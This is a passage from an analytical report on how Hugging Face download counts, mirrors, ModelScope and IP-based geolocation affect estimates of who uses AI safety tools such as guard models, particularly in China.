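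The team tested the effect of the one-year limit by repeating the analysis with a six-month limit and with none. With either limit, concentration among developers and among countries fell for several years and rose again in 2025. Without a limit, older models such as BERT and CLIP made up more of the total. These results support the team's conclusions about the site as a whole, but they don't show that a one-year limit suits safety tools. For a judge classifier, deduplicated downloads with no age limit would be a better measure, preferably alongside a search for public software that loads the classifier in its tests.

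### Removing spikes and comparing models of similar size

Lambert and Brand worked mainly with totals, so they could not deduplicate downloads by user. Instead, they looked for days on which a model had far more downloads than usual. Their test uses the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the daily figures, and sets the limit at 2.5 times this range. If a quarter of a model's days had fewer than 80 downloads and a quarter had more than 120, the range would be 40. In the usual version of the test, any day above 220 downloads (120 plus 2.5 times 40) would then count as an outlier.

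A spike filter catches a bot that downloads a model 5,000 times in one day, but it misses a test job that runs every 30 minutes, because 48 downloads a day soon become part of the normal level. It may also remove real interest, such as downloads by a class of 300 whose professor assigned a little-known guard model. Daily counting reduces one user's steady repeat downloads but keeps a sudden rush of separate users.

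Lambert and Brand applied the filter only to their historical data, which end on 10 July 2025. From August 2025, they added unfiltered monthly downloads to the filtered total. They report that cumulative downloads of the models they track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Most of that year falls after the filtered data end, so some of the sixfold growth could be traffic that the filter would have removed.

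Their other method, the Relative Adoption Metric, compares a new model with popular models in the same size group, since small models are cheaper to run and developers more often use them in tests. The formula is:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads that model m has accumulated t days after its release. C₁₀ is the benchmark for the model's size group, b. It is the tenth-highest download total at the same age among 20 leading models in that group. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-highest total instead of the average because one extremely popular model can pull the average far above what is typical. A score above 1 means that model m is ahead of the benchmark.

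Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had about 166,000 downloads a week after its release, when the benchmark for models of 1 to 5 billion parameters was about 24,000. Dividing the first number by the second gives a score of 6.9 (Lambert and Brand report 6.97, presumably from unrounded figures). After 60 days the score had fallen to 4.09, although the model was still gaining downloads.

The metric corrects for automated traffic only when it affects similar models equally. If a popular project used Qwen3.5-4B in its tests, the model's score would rise without anyone new adopting it. The comparison would also be unfair to guard models, because they have a narrower purpose than the general models in the reference group. A guard model with 4 billion parameters and 12,000 downloads in its first week would score only 0.5, even if no other guard model had ever had more first-week downloads. A useful score for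 guard models would have to compare them with other guard models.

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 prominent language models and deliberately leave out many classifiers, arguing that small, specialised models can dominate download figures while contributing little to technical progress. That makes sense for a study of which laboratories lead the field, but it removes many of the tools that matter here. Their rules admit models that take in and produce text, and exclude embedding models and others that don't generate anything. Llama Guard writes its verdict as text, so the rule on model type would not exclude it. None of the 70 models in their published top-ten lists, one list for each size group, is a guard model. A researcher can check their public list of tracked models before treating a guard model's absence from their charts as a sign of low use.

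### Do cleaned downloads reflect use?

Both teams defend downloads as a measure, with different degrees of confidence. The first version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* called filtered downloads by far the most reliable measure available. The later revision more cautiously treats them as a proxy for relative attention and reuse, replaces much of the language about market power with "usage share", and warns against reading national download shares as direct measures of geopolitical strength. Lambert and Brand find that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data they could obtain.

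Their main comparison is with OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies through one connection. OpenRouter records how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model processes, so its figures measure use, which download counts don't. Lambert and Brand used monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. On both measures, Chinese models overtook American ones in 2025, and the shift was larger on OpenRouter.

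*Economies of Open Intelligence* also considers OpenRouter but does not rely on it. The paper objects that OpenRouter offers a limited selection of models to a limited group of users, and that its figures favour models that developers can't easily reach through another service. A company that runs Llama Guard on its own servers, for example, sends nothing through OpenRouter.

The agreement that Lambert and Brand found is also weaker for companies than for countries. Meta's model family ranked second in cumulative downloads in March 2026, with 476 million, but had disappeared from the monthly OpenRouter figures by August 2025. Qwen led downloads by a wide margin, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026.

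Xiaomi's share came from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that the company released in December 2025. By January it was processing 27.2 percent of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's figures, but Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in downloads. Few people have the hardware to run such a large model, so most of its users probably reach it through hosting companies, which doesn't add to the download count.

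Guard models are usually much smaller, and a company that screens private conversations has good reason to run one on its own machines. None of that use would appear in OpenRouter's data, and the download count might include only the first download. So the broad agreement between the two measures is little help in judging whether a particular guard model is in use, because both could miss the same company's use.

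## Can anyone tell which country a download came from?

Hugging Face can tell which country a request appears to come from, and it sells this information to publishers as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan, but the public can't see it. The national figures in the press measure where the makers of the downloaded models are based, not where the downloads came from.

### Headlines about Chinese downloads

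Many articles confuse the country where a model is downloaded with the country where it was made. SuanNi, in *Why China Overtook the US on Hugging Face*, describes China as the world's largest monthly downloader of open models, then a few lines later calls it the top source of downloads. Red Hot Cyber reports that DeepSeek and Qwen are the most downloaded open models in China, but the data it cites from MIT and Hugging Face rank models by downloads worldwide. The Decoder reports that more than 44 percent of downloads of popular new models "come from China", but according to the caption under its table, the figures show where the models originated.

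Hugging Face's own wording probably contributed to this. Its spring 2026 report refers to "China surpassing the U.S. in monthly downloads and overall downloads", and only the next sentence, which gives the 41 percent figure, makes clear that this means downloads of Chinese models. Other outlets were more careful. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for ‘open’ AI models* refers to Chinese-made models, and The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* attributes the 41 percent to models developed in China.

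Confusing the country where a model was made with the country where it was downloaded can reverse the meaning of a figure. When a developer in Hangzhou downloads Llama Guard, the American share of downloads goes up. If enough developers in Brazil and India switched to Qwen, China's share could rise even while fewer people in China used the site.

### How researchers assign models to countries

The most careful published shares are in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They cover models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

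| Maker's location | Share of downloads |
|---|---|
| Unaffiliated individuals | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 23.8% |
| China | 17.1% |
| United States | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 3.6% |
| India | 3.4% |

The team looked up each organisation's website through its Hugging Face page and recorded the country of its headquarters. It labelled organisations without a main national base "Online" or "International". To protect privacy, it did not assign individuals a country. Models with no country therefore account for 57.6 percent of these downloads, more than China and the United States combined.

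China's lead over the United States is only 1.3 percentage points, so the unassigned models could easily reverse it. If Americans had made the models behind 20 percent of the unassigned downloads and Chinese developers those behind 17 percent, the United States would be slightly ahead. The paper's later revision advises readers to treat the national shares as a record of where organisations are headquartered, because they leave out much of the work of individuals and online groups.

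Repackaged models also complicate the count by country. In this period, lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any developer, with 16.4 percent. It converts other developers' models into formats that run in LM Studio, a desktop program. The team classified it as an international or online group, so a download of its copy of a Qwen model doesn't count towards China's share.

For some of its charts, the team used a different rule, which credits each download to the maker of the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes the steps:

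1. Start with the downloaded model and look up the model it was made from.
2. If it has several parents, follow the first one listed.
3. Repeat until reaching a model with no known parent.
4. Credit the download to that model's maker and country.

The choice of rule makes a large difference. Germany has only 0.4 percent of downloads in the figures for recent models, but it is one of the most prominent countries in the chart that credits original makers. This is probably because many people publish adapters for FLUX, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs.

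Neither the uploader's country nor the original maker's country is the right label for every safety tool. If an American company trains a Qwen model to recognise dangerous requests and publishes the result as a guard model, the safety work is American, so the uploader's country is the better label. If the company only quantizes Qwen3Guard, the safety work is still Chinese, so the original maker's country is better. Researchers studying cross-border use have to choose between the two labels for each tool before they look at any downloads.

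### Why the Chinese share is 17, 41 or 44 percent

Sources give three different figures for China's share. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that Hugging Face's figure of 41 percent covers February 2025 to February 2026, and puts the United States at 36.5 percent.

| Source | China | United States | No country | Downloads included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | 17.1% | 15.8% | 57.6% | Deduplicated; models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
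| The Decoder, from the paper's public dashboard | 44.2% | 27.9% | 21.1% | Raw; downloads in 2025 of models less than a year old |
| Hugging Face, with details from daily.dev | 41% | 36.5% | Unknown | February 2025 to February 2026; counting rules unknown |

Repeated downloads explain part of the gap between 17 and 44 percent. The Decoder's table lists 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models in 2025, more than the 2.2 billion deduplicated downloads the paper counts for all countries over five years. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, point out that the public data include repeat downloads by users who fetch a model each time they need it and by users trying to push up its count.

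They add that LM Studio users need to download a model only once to keep using it. Deduplication therefore removes few downloads from the counts for models like these, but many from the counts for models that servers load repeatedly. This could be why models with no country have a much larger share in the paper than on the dashboard. The dashboard may also credit repackaged models to their original makers, which would make many repackaged Qwen models count toward China's total, but The Decoder's article doesn't specify whether it does.

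Hugging Face's 41 percent is harder to explain. In that breakdown, China and the United States account for 77.5 percent of downloads, which leaves 22.5 percent for everyone else. Yet the same report attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and groups with no clear geographic base. Both can be true only if the share with no clear base fell steeply in the last year, or if the 41 percent was calculated with a different total or attribution rule.

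Hugging Face may have left out models with no country. Leaving them out of the paper's figures gives China 40.3 percent (17.1 divided by 42.4) and the United States 37.3 percent, very close to Hugging Face's 41 and 36.5. The match could be a coincidence, since the two periods overlap by only about six months and the paper's downloads are deduplicated. Still, the difference between 17 percent in one article and 41 percent in another isn't enough to conclude that China's share more than doubled in between.

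### Who can see where users are

Publishers who pay Hugging Face can export daily download figures, but the standard file doesn't include the downloader's country. It has only five columns: repository type, repository name, total downloads, date and that day's downloads. Hugging Face's guide for researchers directs them to public snapshots and an interface for repository metadata, and doesn't mention location data.

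| Place to look | Country information | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model page | None about users | Everyone |
| Standard publisher export | None | The publisher, on a paid team or enterprise plan |
| Request logs | Country and region or city of each request | The publisher, with an add-on to Enterprise Plus |
| Access form for a gated model | Country the applicant selects, if the form asks | The publisher |

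The request logs are the most detailed source. According to Hugging Face, each line records one download-related request for one of the publisher's own models or datasets. It gives the time, repository, type of request, country, region or city, and user agent (text that identifies the software making the request).

The logs also contain an anonymous code for each user. Hugging Face creates it by hashing the user's account ID, or their IP address if they haven't signed in. Hashing gives the same code for the same input every time and nobody can reverse it, so a publisher can recognise repeated requests without learning who sent them.

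With these logs, Meta could estimate how many Chinese users Llama Guard had in a given month. It could remove requests that only check for a new version, exclude obvious test software by its user agent, and count the distinct codes that remain for China. In the earlier example, the start-up's eight servers made 240 requests and the large Chinese company made one. If all eight servers signed in with the same account, Meta would count one user in each country.

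Meta would have to total the logs by country itself, because Hugging Face doesn't supply totals. It would also need rules for cases such as an account that appears in Shanghai on Monday and Singapore on Tuesday. Meta could do this only for its own models, so comparing Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard would require logs from both Meta and Alibaba, or Hugging Face's own records.

Publishers can learn about users more easily by gating a model, which means requiring people to request access before they download the files. Publishers can also add their own questions to the request form. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, which describes how this works for datasets, lists a menu of countries as one of the available question types. The form for *My-Gated-Model*, an empty demonstration model, has fields for the applicant's country, affiliation and intended use.

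The publisher can download a list of applicants' names, usernames, email addresses and request dates, and can see their answers to its extra questions. An email address at a Chinese university is fairly good evidence of where someone works, perhaps better than an IP address.

The countries people enter on Hugging Face access forms are an imperfect record of who downloads the files. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, never to whole organisations, so a company with 5,000 engineers may appear as a single applicant. Some applicants never download the files. The demonstration form asks only for "Country", so a researcher from Hangzhou working in California could answer China or the United States. Applicants who expect to be refused because of their country also have a reason to choose a different one.

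*Economies of Open Intelligence* names Meta's Llama series among the major gated models. People must sign in to download a gated model, so a publisher with the request logs would have an account code for every download and would not have to rely on IP addresses. The publisher could then compare how many applicants chose China as their country with how many accounts downloaded the model from Chinese IP addresses. A large gap would suggest that many users in China connect through other countries.

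### What Hugging Face has published about users' locations

Hugging Face states in its spring 2026 report that models and datasets typically get the most use in the regions where they were developed. It suggests that developers often prefer models that represent their languages well and meet similar technical needs. The accompanying chart is credited to Hugging Face's own data, but the text doesn't give the period, the number of models or the method for locating users.

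This is a claim about user countries, which makes it unusual and valuable. It could easily mislead someone interested in safety tools, though. Suppose the downloads of two guard models were as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Downloads from the United States | Downloads from China |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 600 | 400 |
| Qwen3Guard | 200 | 300 |

Both models have more downloads at home than abroad, as Hugging Face describes, but 400 of the 700 downloads from China, or 57 percent, are of the American model. An official would therefore be wrong to conclude from Hugging Face's statement that Chinese developers mostly use Chinese guard models.

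The language explanation may also fit some safety tools better than others. A company that screens Chinese conversations needs a guard model that understands Chinese, and probably needs it to fit Chinese content rules, so it has good reasons to choose a domestic model. Researchers choose a sparse autoencoder based on the model they study, regardless of their own language.

*Hugging Face Repository Downloads Analysis*, a dashboard that yjernite put on the site, comes closer to what the official needs. It has a map and lets users explore downloads by organisation, repository, country and date, so in principle someone could look up a figure for Llama Guard in China. But the page doesn't explain where its data come from, which dates and repositories they cover, or how it assigns a download to a country. It also doesn't define the several adjustments users can make to the map's figures. Without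 those details from its maker, the dashboard's figures aren't fit to quote.

The dashboard suggests that someone with access to Hugging Face's data has already sorted downloads by repository and country. The company's storage team has a Hugging Face page that links to a visualisation of a day of global upload traffic, which is further evidence that the company can tell where requests come from. The main obstacle to publishing country figures is therefore unlikely to be technical.

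### What an IP address can show

Hugging Face's guide doesn't explain how the company determines the country in its request logs. Websites usually do this by looking up the IP address in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The lookup locates the connection through which a request reached the site, and that connection may be far from the person who wanted the model.

| User | User country | Country likely to appear in the log |
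|---|---|---|
| Student in Beijing whose VPN connects through Tokyo | China | Japan |
| Company in Ohio that runs its servers in a Dublin data centre | United States | Ireland |
| Engineer in Shanghai whose employer sends all traffic through its Seattle office | China | United States |
| Company in Hangzhou that rents servers in Malaysia | China | Malaysia |
| American visitor using hotel internet in Shenzhen | Depends on whether location or employer decides | China |

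A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites receive that server's address instead of the person's. People in China have a particular reason to use one because China blocks Hugging Face. Cloud companies have a similar effect on a larger scale because they let customers choose the region where their servers run, and customers may pick the cheapest region or the one nearest their own users.

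A Chinese company that rents servers abroad to run a chatbot may keep its guard model in the same data centre, so its downloads would appear under the country where the servers are. If a new export rule made such rentals harder and some companies moved their work back to China, downloads from Chinese addresses could rise even though nobody had adopted a new tool.

Most of these errors make Chinese use look smaller than it is, because many people in China have reasons to route their traffic through other countries, while relatively few people elsewhere have a reason to route theirs through China. If 500 separate accounts downloaded Llama Guard from Chinese addresses, that would be fairly strong evidence that people in China had fetched it, but a count of five would be weak evidence that hardly anyone there had.

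A simple formula shows how much depends on the routing:

S = h × C + f × (N − C)

N is the total number of users, C is the number actually in China, and S is the number who appear to be in China. The share of users in China whose requests show a Chinese address is h, and the share of users elsewhere whose requests show one is f.

Suppose 88 of a guard model's 1,000 users show a Chinese address, including 1 percent of the users who are outside China. If 80 percent of users in China show a Chinese address, the model has about 99 users there. If only 40 percent do, it has 200. The log would be identical in both cases, and nobody knows what the real percentage is. A gating form could help estimate it if applicants answered honestly.

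Changes over time are no more reliable. If more Chinese developers started using VPNs, h would fall, and the log could show a decline in Chinese users even if their real number had grown. The count also depends on how China is defined. Hong Kong and Macau have their own codes in the international standard for country codes, so an analyst who counts only requests with China's code leaves them out.

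The region or city field may help the publisher catch some of these errors. A cluster of requests from a town known mainly for its data centres probably comes from rented servers, and the publisher could count those requests separately instead of assigning them to that country. The users' real countries would remain unknown, but traffic from a Malaysian data centre would no longer look like a surge of interest among Malaysian developers.

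### Publishing totals for each country

The most obvious remedy is for publishers or Hugging Face to release user counts by country, leaving out countries with too few users. A publisher with the request logs could do this for its own tools if its contract allows. Hugging Face could use the same method for every tool on the site, which would make the figures for American and Chinese tools comparable.

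Other organisations already release figures of this kind. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF, 2026), which shares records of where species live, publishes files of downloads by country for each year and month. PyPI releases country data for package installs. Hugging Face does something similar for coding agents, publishing each agent's share of traffic but not the total.

However, shares alone wouldn't show how many people in each country use a safety tool. If 12 percent of a guard model's users were in China, that could mean 6 people out of 50 or 6,000 out of 50,000. Multiplying the share by the public download count wouldn't give the number of users, because that count measures requests rather than people. A useful release would include at least a rough range for the number of users, such as 100 to 500.

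Even totals without names can expose people. Suppose Hugging Face reported that a tool had 1,000 users and published counts for every country except Mongolia, which it withheld because Mongolia had fewer than ten. If the published counts added up to 993, anyone could subtract and find that Mongolia had seven. If only one laboratory there worked on AI safety, its use of the tool would be easy to guess. Monthly figures add another risk. If a country went from 10 users to 11 just after a company there announced a new project, the increase could suggest that the company had started using the tool.

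Hugging Face could reduce these risks by combining small countries into one group, rounding the numbers and publishing every three months. It has been cautious in similar cases, for example by hashing IDs in the request logs. Users in a country that blocks the site may be more exposed than others, so a minimum download count that is adequate for Canada might be too low for China.

A minimum size would also hide many of the tools that matter here. If 150 researchers in 30 countries used a sparse autoencoder, the average would be five per country, and a minimum of ten might hide nearly every country. Hugging Face could get around this by combining tools, for example by reporting how many people in China downloaded at least one American interpretability tool in a quarter, counting each person once. That would lose detail about individual tools, but it would answer the official's question more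 directly than a long list of model pages.

Publishing the figures would give people new reasons to manipulate them. If diplomats began to treat Chinese downloads of an American guard model as a sign of shared safety practice, the model's publisher could create 500 accounts and download it through Chinese IP addresses. Counting each user once would not prevent this, and for a specialised tool the 500 accounts could outnumber the real users.

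Hugging Face could count only accounts that have existed for several months or have done other things on the site. This would also exclude some genuine newcomers and everyone who downloads without signing in. It could publish figures with and without the restriction, so that readers would know to be careful when the two differ widely.

Companies can also have reasons to hide their use of a tool. A Chinese company might not want its government to know that it relies on an American tool, or might worry that the US government would restrict the tool if the figures showed heavy Chinese use. It could download the model through a server in Singapore at almost no cost. American companies that use Chinese guard models could do the same if their customers disapproved.

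Despite these problems, a trial with a few widely used guard models seems worthwhile. Quarterly ranges for the number of signed-in users in each country would reveal little about any individual, and officials could at least learn whether a tool has tens or thousands of visible Chinese users. Meta and Alibaba would be natural participants because each makes a guard model that developers in the other's country might use. They would first need to agree on counting rules, or their figures would be as hard to compare as the 17 and 44 percent.

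## What happens to the count when someone in China downloads a model?

When a developer in mainland China downloads a model, the model's Hugging Face count may rise as usual or stay the same, or the count for another copy of the model may rise instead. The result depends mainly on how the developer gets around China's block on the site. Even when Hugging Face counts the request, it will often log it as coming from another country.

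### The block on Hugging Face

Chiu (2024), writing for the news site Rest of World, dates the start of the block to 7 May 2023, using data from GFWeb, a platform that continuously tests millions of websites from inside and outside China. The block seems to have been patchy at first. According to L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu couldn't open Hugging Face on 8 May, but access soon returned. Access failed again from at least 12 September, and by October people in China needed a VPN to reach Hugging Face.

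Hugging Face confirmed the problem on 20 October 2023. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* that a spokesperson blamed government regulations and said the company could do little. The trigger for the block is unclear, but both Matsakis and L-Squared suspect the generative AI rules that took effect that August, which require companies to register public AI services and follow existing content limits.

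There is less evidence about access today. Loke and Casper still described the site as banned in 2026. Voidly's monitoring page, *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?*, showed no result on 30 November 2026 because Voidly had paused its checks. In the forum thread *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, users report that hf.space, the address for Spaces (small apps that people run in a browser), has stopped loading too. It had worked in China long after the main site stopped. One reply points out that nobody has formally measured the change, so these reports are anecdotal. If they are right, people in China have lost a way to try a guard model without downloading it.

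According to L-Squared, researchers at companies and universities tend to have legal means to use a VPN to get around the block, while individual programmers and beginners may not have a stable VPN. Some may also be afraid to use one after a widely reported case in which a programmer lost three years' salary for doing so. Researchers at companies and universities therefore probably make up a larger share of the Chinese users who still connect to Hugging Face themselves than of Chinese developers as a whole.

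The block also complicates comparisons over time, because it began partway through the period covered by the download records behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. If someone sorted those records by user country and found that Chinese downloads of a tool fell in late 2023, developers in China might have switched to another source rather than stopped using the tool.

### Following a request through a mirror

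Many developers in China use a mirror, a site that relays or stores copies of another site's files. According to its home page, HF-Mirror (hf-mirror.com) is a public-interest project that helps developers in China download models and datasets quickly and reliably.

Using a mirror takes one line of configuration. The HF_ENDPOINT setting determines which site Hugging Face's Python library contacts. If an engineer in Hangzhou sets it to hf-mirror.com and runs a script that loads Llama Guard, the library requests the model's settings file, config.json, from the mirror. Hugging Face counts requests for that file as downloads.

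The effect on the count depends on how the mirror is built. A relay forwards the engineer's request to Hugging Face and returns the response. Hugging Face can count the request as usual, but it comes from the mirror's IP address instead of the engineer's. That address is probably outside mainland China, because the mirror must be able to reach Hugging Face.

A mirror that works as a cache keeps a copy of each requested file and gives it to later users. *Olah*, a program for running such mirrors, saves files in blocks as people download them, which its developers contrast with a simple relay. If 5,000 people download Llama Guard's config.json from a cache, Hugging Face may count only the first request.

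A caching mirror can also check with Hugging Face that a file hasn't changed before sending the user its own copy. If it does this with a HEAD request for config.json every time, Hugging Face counts a download every time, just as it would if the mirror were a relay.

A mirror can treat small and large files differently. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* explains that a request for a stored file can start at huggingface.co and then be redirected to a separate file server. A mirror could pass that redirect to the user or fetch the file itself. Its operator would save the most bandwidth by caching the weights, which can be many gigabytes, and might not cache a settings file of a few kilobytes.

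Such a split would distort comparisons between formats. Hugging Face would still count nearly all downloads of a guard model in the standard format, because the mirror would still relay requests for config.json. It could miss nearly all downloads of a GGUF copy of the same model, because for that format it counts requests for the weight file.

### Is hf-mirror.com a relay or a cache?

The instructions on HF-Mirror don't explain whether the site relays or caches files. The best clues are in *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录*, a note on bugs in Hugging Face's library that the site's operator, padeoe, wrote in about March 2024. In one case, padeoe tried to upload a folder through the mirror, and the program stopped with an error because it received a repository address on huggingface.co when it expected one on hf-mirror.com. Uploading through the same mirror with a different command still worked.

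hf-mirror.com must have passed these requests on to Hugging Face, because a mirror that only stored copies could not upload anything there. The note also includes an error message for a failed dataset request, with a request ID that looks like one from Hugging Face's servers. This is fairly good evidence that the mirror relayed requests to create repositories and look up information about them. It doesn't show what the mirror did with config.json or weights, and padeoe may have changed the design since.

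Anyone with a Hugging Face account could test this cheaply:

1. Publish two small models that nobody else has a reason to download, each with a config.json.
2. Request the first model's config.json 100 times through hf-mirror.com, and the second model's 100 times directly from Hugging Face.
3. Wait for both public counts to update and compare them.

If both counts rose by about 100, the mirror's requests would be reaching Hugging Face. If the first rose by only one or two, the mirror would be serving a stored copy. A second pair of models in GGUF format would show whether the mirror treats weights differently. According to pyVideoTrans, a video translation program that downloads its models from the mirror, the mirror limits how many requests a user can send, so the tester would have to spread them out.

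hf-mirror.com is not the only mirror. Sufy CDN's *Huggingface 镜像站* offers another that works through the same HF_ENDPOINT setting. A CDN, or content delivery network, normally works by storing copies of files close to users, so this one may well cache models, but its instructions don't settle the matter. Even a clear result for hf-mirror.com would cover only part of the traffic.

Some developers use a mirror without choosing to. pyVideoTrans uses hf-mirror.com by default, and so does MindNLP, a library for language models, according to MindNLP's *Use mirror to download models and datasets*. A student in Berlin who uses MindNLP and hasn't changed the default also downloads through the Chinese mirror. An analyst who labelled all traffic from the mirror's address in Hugging Face's logs as Chinese would include hers.

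Unreliable mirrors can also raise the raw count. pyVideoTrans warns of frequent failures and timeouts on hf-mirror.com. Suppose a developer's connection breaks three times during a large download. Each time the script restarts, the library checks config.json again. If the mirror relays those checks, one person adds at least four downloads before running the model.

### Counting each user once

If Hugging Face uses IP addresses to identify people who haven't signed in, the users of a relay look like a few people downloading the same model repeatedly, because their requests all come from the same few addresses. The daily count in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which removes repeated requests, can then remove most of these users too.

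The table shows what would happen if 1,000 people in China each fetched the same guard model once on the same day. It assumes that each fetch sends one counted request and that nobody signs in except where noted. The addresses are invented.

| Route | Raw downloads | Downloads with each user counted once a day | Country in the request log |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPNs that share 50 addresses in Japan | 1,000 | 50 | Japan |
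| Relay with one address in Singapore | 1,000 | 1 | Singapore |
| The same relay, with each person using their own access token | 1,000 | 1,000 | Singapore |
| Cache in Singapore that fetches the file once | 1 | 1 | Singapore |
| ModelScope | 0 | 0 | None |

An access token is a code that identifies a Hugging Face account. Tokens let Hugging Face tell the relay's users apart, although it still records the wrong country for them. People need a token to download a gated model, so the daily count should be more accurate for gated models than for open ones. If an American guard model is gated and a Chinese one is open, the American one could appear to have many more users among people who download through the same relay.

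A relay can attach each user's original IP address to the request it passes on. It is undocumented whether hf-mirror.com does this, or whether Hugging Face would use the address. Without the original addresses, the raw count may be a better guide than the deduplicated count to a tool's use through a relay, although the deduplicated count is usually better for developers who connect directly.

### ModelScope and other Chinese sites

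Developers in China can also avoid Hugging Face altogether by using Alibaba's ModelScope, which has grown quickly since the block. L-Squared reported that ModelScope had over 1,000 models, 2 million developers and 45 million cumulative downloads at the end of July 2023. It now has more than 120,000 models, according to China Economic Net's *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (2026), still a small fraction of the more than two million public models on Hugging Face.

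Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said ModelScope had more than 33 million developers from 239 countries and regions, according to People's Daily Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025, so ModelScope would have far more users but far fewer models. The two companies may count users differently, though. Tsai didn't explain whether a developer is someone with an account, someone who has downloaded a model or anyone who has visited the site. The figure of 239 covers nearly every country and territory in the world, so a single visitor may be enough for a place to be counted.

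ModelScope's download counts are also hard to interpret, because neither China Economic Net nor People's Daily Online reports what the site counts as a download. L-Squared gives no rule for the 2023 total either. That total works out at about 22 downloads per developer. With only about 1,000 models on the site, it seems more likely that ModelScope counted repeat downloads, individual files or both than that each developer fetched 22 different models. Until someone finds or tests the rule, an analyst can't say whether 1,000 ModelScope downloads of a guard model came from 1,000 people, 50 people or one server downloading it repeatedly.

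Some software selects ModelScope automatically. Xinference, a program for running models, normally downloads from Hugging Face but switches to ModelScope when the computer's system language is Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources*. Language is a rough guide to location. A student from Hangzhou using a Chinese-language laptop in California would download from ModelScope, while an engineer in Shanghai using an English-language server would download from Hugging Face.

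An American model can be on ModelScope because its maker published it there or because someone else uploaded a copy. The account name shows who uploaded it. An official release shows that the maker wanted to reach the site's users. A third party's copy shows only that one person thought it worth uploading, although many downloads would suggest wider interest. Several people may upload the same tool, which splits its downloads across several pages. A copy may also be out of date or altered, and an analyst can check whether it is exact by comparing the hashes of its weight files with those of the original.

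Other Chinese sites also host models. MindNLP lets users download from Wisemodel, Gitee AI and AI快站, with a warning that no single site has every model. Baidu's AI Studio is another, but in 2023 contributors had to use Baidu's own machine-learning framework, which meant extra work for anyone who used the more common PyTorch. L-Squared also found that Chinese companies were reluctant to put models on competitors' sites. A researcher looking for Chinese use of a tool would therefore have to check several sites, since a low count on ModelScope might only mean that the tool's users download it elsewhere.

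When the mirror fails, pyVideoTrans suggests downloading packaged models from a GitHub page. Hugging Face and ModelScope don't count these downloads.

### Why the totals can't be added together

The sum of a tool's Hugging Face and ModelScope downloads is not a reliable measure of its total use. The two sites may count different things, and even if each counted every user exactly once, the sum would double-count anyone who used both. A guard model with 900 users on Hugging Face and 600 on ModelScope could have anywhere from 900 users in total, if everyone on ModelScope also used Hugging Face, to 1,500, if nobody used both. Developers have good reasons to use both, for example when one site is slow or has an older version of the model.

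An analyst also cannot assume that the 600 ModelScope users are in China and the 900 Hugging Face users are elsewhere, because ModelScope has users abroad and people in China reach Hugging Face through VPNs and mirrors. Without location data from both companies, the number of users in China could be anything from zero to 1,500.

Subtracting Hugging Face downloads from the total for all platforms is also an unreliable way to count downloads on ModelScope and other sites. China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in 2026 and more than 3 billion across all platforms. The difference of about 955 million includes earlier Hugging Face downloads, because the Hugging Face figure covers only part of 2026 while the total goes back to the first Qwen models. Lambert and Brand counted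 325.4 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, so at least a third of the difference came from Hugging Face.

### Gated models and ungated copies

Gating makes an American model harder to get from China even when the publisher approves every request. HF-Mirror doesn't support logins, in order to protect users' accounts. According to its instructions, users have to request access and create a token on Hugging Face's own site, then use the token to download through the mirror. Someone in China therefore has to get around the block on Hugging Face at least once before they can download a gated model from the mirror. A developer who only wants to test a guard model briefly may well choose an ungated one instead.

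Publishers can also reject requests for access. In hallowheart's *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user who gives the Harbin Institute of Technology as an affiliation asks Meta to reconsider a rejected request for SAM 3, a general image model, for research on robots. The user doesn't mention being given a reason. This is one complaint about a model that isn't a safety tool, so it doesn't show that Meta refuses Chinese applicants in general or that it refuses them access to Llama Guard.

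People who can't get access to a gated model can often find an ungated copy. A Chinese tutorial, *Huggingface镜像网站下载语言模型方法*, gives a command for downloading a Llama 2 model through hf-mirror.com from an account called NousResearch, without a token. Its command for Meta's own repository includes a token. The tutorial doesn't present the copy as a way around a refusal, but someone who had been refused access could use it that way.

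Downloads of such a copy are counted on the uploader's page, not Meta's, and don't appear in Meta's request logs. Suppose Meta turned down 100 applicants in China for a guard model and 60 of them downloaded a copy instead. Meta's records would show 100 applicants who never got the model, even though 60 of them were using it.

An analyst can also credit a copy to the wrong country. If a Chinese company uploaded an exact copy of Llama Guard and the analyst sorted models by uploader, a developer in Hangzhou who used the copy would appear to be using a Chinese-made model.

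### One download for a whole company

Large organisations often download a model once and pass it around internally. Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* describes how they can do this with Dragonfly, a file-sharing system originally built for Alibaba's scale. In its example, a company has 200 machines that each need a 130-gigabyte model. Downloading it separately to each machine would transfer 26 terabytes. With Dragonfly, one machine fetches the model from Hugging Face or ModelScope and shares each piece with the others as it arrives. This cuts the transfer from the outside site by 99.5 percent, to about 130 gigabytes.

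The raw download count could drop by about as much, from 200 to one or two, though counting each user once a day would narrow the gap.

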